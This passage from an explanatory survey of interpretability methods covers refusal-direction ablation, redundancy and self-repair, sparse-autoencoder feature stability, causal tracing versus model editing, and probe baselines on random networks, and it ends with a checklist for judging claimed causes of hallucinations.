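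$$\text{Model A: } d = W + \frac{U}{10} \qquad\qquad \text{Model B: } d = \max(U, W)$$

A researcher suspects that $U$ causes the refusals and runs these experiments:

| Name | Change | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Push $U$ to 100 | Declines ($d = 10$) | Declines ($d = 100$) |
| Unfamiliar | Remove $U$ | Declines ($d = 10$) | Declines ($d = 10$) |
| Familiar | Set $U$ to 10, its natural value | Answers ($d = 1$) | Declines ($d = 10$) |
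| Unfamiliar | Remove $W$ | Answers ($d = 1$) | Declines ($d = 10$) |
| Unfamiliar | Remove both | Answers ($d = 0$) | Answers ($d = 0$) |

In both models, steering $U$ succeeds and removing it has no effect. These results show that a strong enough push on $U$ makes the model decline, and that the model can decline without $U$. They don't show that $U$ normally causes refusals, because in model A it hardly matters. They also don't justify dismissing $U$, because in model B its natural value is enough to cause a refusal. Two of the other experiments, setting $U$ to 10 and removing $W$, distinguish the models. The "unknown" feature in Gemma behaves more like $U$ in model A, and the Llama direction behaves more like $U$ in model B.

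Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help with model B, because "$U$ causes refusals" and "$W$ causes refusals" are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues prove this for a similar network, in which two units copy the input and either can produce the output. A researcher can show that both units have an effect only by changing each one separately.

In model B, the backup is active all along, whereas in self-repair a component changes what it does because another has been removed. Suppose $W$ is normally 0 but rises to 10 when someone removes $U$. The model still declines, so $U$ looks irrelevant even though it alone made the model decline before the removal. To detect this, a researcher must remove $U$ while holding $W$ at 0. In a real model, it is much harder to know which components to hold. Researchers call self-repair the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it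 lost one. Earlier studies found it among attention layers and attention heads.

A behaviour can also depend on the same direction at many layers and tokens. When the researchers removed Gemma's refusal direction at one layer and token, refusals fell by 6 points, compared with 45 points when they removed it at every layer and token.

### Removing features that stand for one word

For most features, it isn't obvious what removing them should do. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (July 2026) chose features that are each associated with a single word, because removing one should make that word less likely. They tested 208 layers across seven combinations of a model and a family of autoencoders, and compared each feature with a random one of similar strength.

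In 178 of the 208 layers, removing the single-word features lowered their words' scores significantly more than removing the random ones. The method therefore works, but many of the effects were small, so a feature can be "necessary" in the statistical sense without the model depending on it much. The average score fell by 0.063 for ordinary nouns and by 0.52 for numbers. If the other words' scores stay the same, this lowers the odds of a noun by about 6% and the odds of a number by about 41%.

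Redundancy also varied. Cho and colleagues translated the vector at the same layer into a ranking of words, before and after removing the feature. They counted a word as recovered if its rank number at most doubled, for example from 20th to 40th. With LlamaScope, a published collection of autoencoders, 96% to 98% of words recovered, compared with 62% to 71% for the others, apart from one case of 91%. A high rate may mean that other features supply the same word, or that the removed feature contributed little.

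Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how researchers trained the autoencoders. However, their full tests used LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other autoencoders only on Gemma models, so the difference could come from the models instead.

The effect of removing a feature also depends on its layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing late features changed the output 13 to 30 times as much as removing early ones, and in the smaller Gemma 3 1B about 3 to 4 times as much. In both models, removing early features disrupted subsequent layers 4 to 16 times as much as removing late ones. Someone who checks only the final output could therefore miss much of what an early feature does.

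### Editing where the fact is not stored

Even a correct diagnosis may not show where to make the repair. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts in GPT-2 XL, then developed ROME, which changes a fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact shows where best to edit it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and used ROME at nine layers to insert falsehoods, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

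Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the tracing effect was slightly negatively correlated with edit success (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME may have been too successful for this to be a fair test. Its average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left room for tracing to explain more, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

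Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model has accumulated over many others. Tracing shows where a model carries a fact on its way to the output, which is not necessarily the best place to change it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* later found that whether the two places match depends on the model. Causal tracing agreed closely with two other ways of locating facts. The traced layers were also the best ones to edit in one model, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.33 in the other.

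Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right place in the model. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how weak this evidence can be. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, and made the model more truthful by steering them. When Wang and Veitch steered random heads in the same way, it worked much less well, which seemed to confirm that the probes had found the right heads.

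The researchers then trained an edit for each set of heads to be as effective as possible. Edits to random heads often worked as well as edits to the chosen heads, and about as well as training without any restriction to particular heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five worked just as well, and none of the five had stood out in the probe results. The random heads had failed at first because the steering directions were poor. So a comparison with random components is convincing only if researchers have tried hard to make the random ones work.

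Knowing the mechanism can still help with repair. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the MLP layers that look up a fact from the parts that turn it into an answer. The researchers changed which sports three models associated with particular athletes. Edits to the lookup layers carried over better to multiple-choice questions, and the old facts were less likely to return when the researchers retrained the models on half of them. Edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than training the whole model. Guo and colleagues think tracing tends to pick out the parts that produce the answer, so the model can still use the old fact after an edit there when a question comes in another format.

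*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) also supports choosing the location carefully. The researchers removed abilities measured by WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, by changing a limited number of components. Changing traced components worked better than changing the same number of random ones, most clearly when the researchers could change only a few.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

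Méloux and colleagues ran probes on random networks to see how easily the method finds something. They first trained probes on BERT, an older language model from Google, to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews, using 1,000 sentences. The probes on every layer did much better than guessing. The researchers then replaced BERT's weights with random ones, trained new probes, and repeated this 100 times. The probes on the real BERT did not do significantly better than those on the random versions at any layer.

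This is probably because a random network still gives each word its own vector. The average of these vectors over a sentence roughly reflects which words the sentence contains, and the probe itself can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. The probe's success doesn't show that BERT had computed the reviewer's opinion.

Their test calculates how often a random network would do as well. If $B$ is the number of random networks and $k$ of them score at least as high as the real one, then

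$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If 7 out of 100 random networks match the real one, $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to bring $p$ below 0.05 if none matches.

Some findings pass a comparison with random layers. The researchers trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Probes on the model's word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between trained and random was far too large to be due to chance.

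Sparse autoencoders need similar checks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model and kept those parts fixed during training. When a probe could use five features, the partly random versions scored only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones. A good score on this kind of benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

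Beating a random network is a weak test, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. A random network can't refuse a request or invent a plausible citation, so beating one shows only that a signal depends on training. Someone diagnosing refusals should also compare the model with a version from before safety training, or repeat the analysis with shuffled labels. Méloux and colleagues don't ask for these checks in exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

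### Different features from the same data

An autoencoder's features also depend on its random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, but only 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000 features.

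As more autoencoders were trained, the share of features found in only one of them fell slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had good explanations, so an interpretable feature isn't necessarily reproducible. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, although an older design that uses the sparsity penalty described earlier was more consistent. A researcher who blames an invented citation on one feature might therefore find no similar feature in a second dictionary. Lists of H-neurons were similarly unstable.

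Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report partly reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another autoencoder's dictionary about 75% of the time on average. This is much higher than 30%, but they used a smaller model and dictionary and compared only decoder vectors. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing the stable features made GPT-2's predictions much worse than removing four times as many unstable ones, many of which represented punctuation or fragments of words.

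Different dictionaries may also describe the same activation in different ways. Suppose one has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first describes the activation (3, 1) with strengths of 3 and 1, and the second with about 2.8 and 1.4. Both are correct, and removing both features from the activation has the same effect with either dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features behave somewhat like this, because as a group they cover a similar region of activation space in every dictionary. In such cases, researchers can trust a claim about the group more than a claim about one feature.

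Unstable features may still matter for diagnosis. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their small average effect doesn't rule out a large effect in a rare failure.

In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) argue that better training won't solve the problem, because an autoencoder learns to reproduce the activations at one layer regardless of how the model transforms them afterwards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, enough data uniquely determines a different description, a set of numbers that summarise how activations change from layer to layer. But this description isn't readable. On a standard test, its components predicted the effects of removal less accurately than did principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

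Researchers can't yet get explanations that are both unique and readable, so they should check whether a diagnosis holds up under a different method, as the Dallas explanation did when researchers traced neurons instead of transcoder features. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. For example, tracing neurons avoids the error terms in attribution graphs. Two autoencoders trained in the same way could easily share a flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

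### A checklist for judging a claimed cause

These questions apply to any claim to have found the cause of a hallucination or harmful output:

1. Which kind of failure did the researchers study, and in how many cases did they test the cause?
2. Did they predict the result in advance, on names, wordings and subjects they hadn't used to find the cause?
3. Does the feature change the model's behaviour at values it takes naturally, or only when someone pushes it much further?
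4. Does adding the cause produce the failure, and does removing it prevent the failure? If removal did nothing, did the researchers look for backups and self-repair?
5. Did they compare the cause with random components of the same size, and try to find the best edit for those too?
6. Does the method find an equally good explanation in a random network, or in a version of the model that doesn't have the failure?
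7. Does the cause reappear with a different random seed, and with a method that has different weaknesses?
8. Did the failure arise by itself? A fault that researchers planted may be easier to find.
9. If the researchers claim a repair, does it work on reworded questions without causing needless refusals or other damage, and does it beat better instructions or ordinary training?
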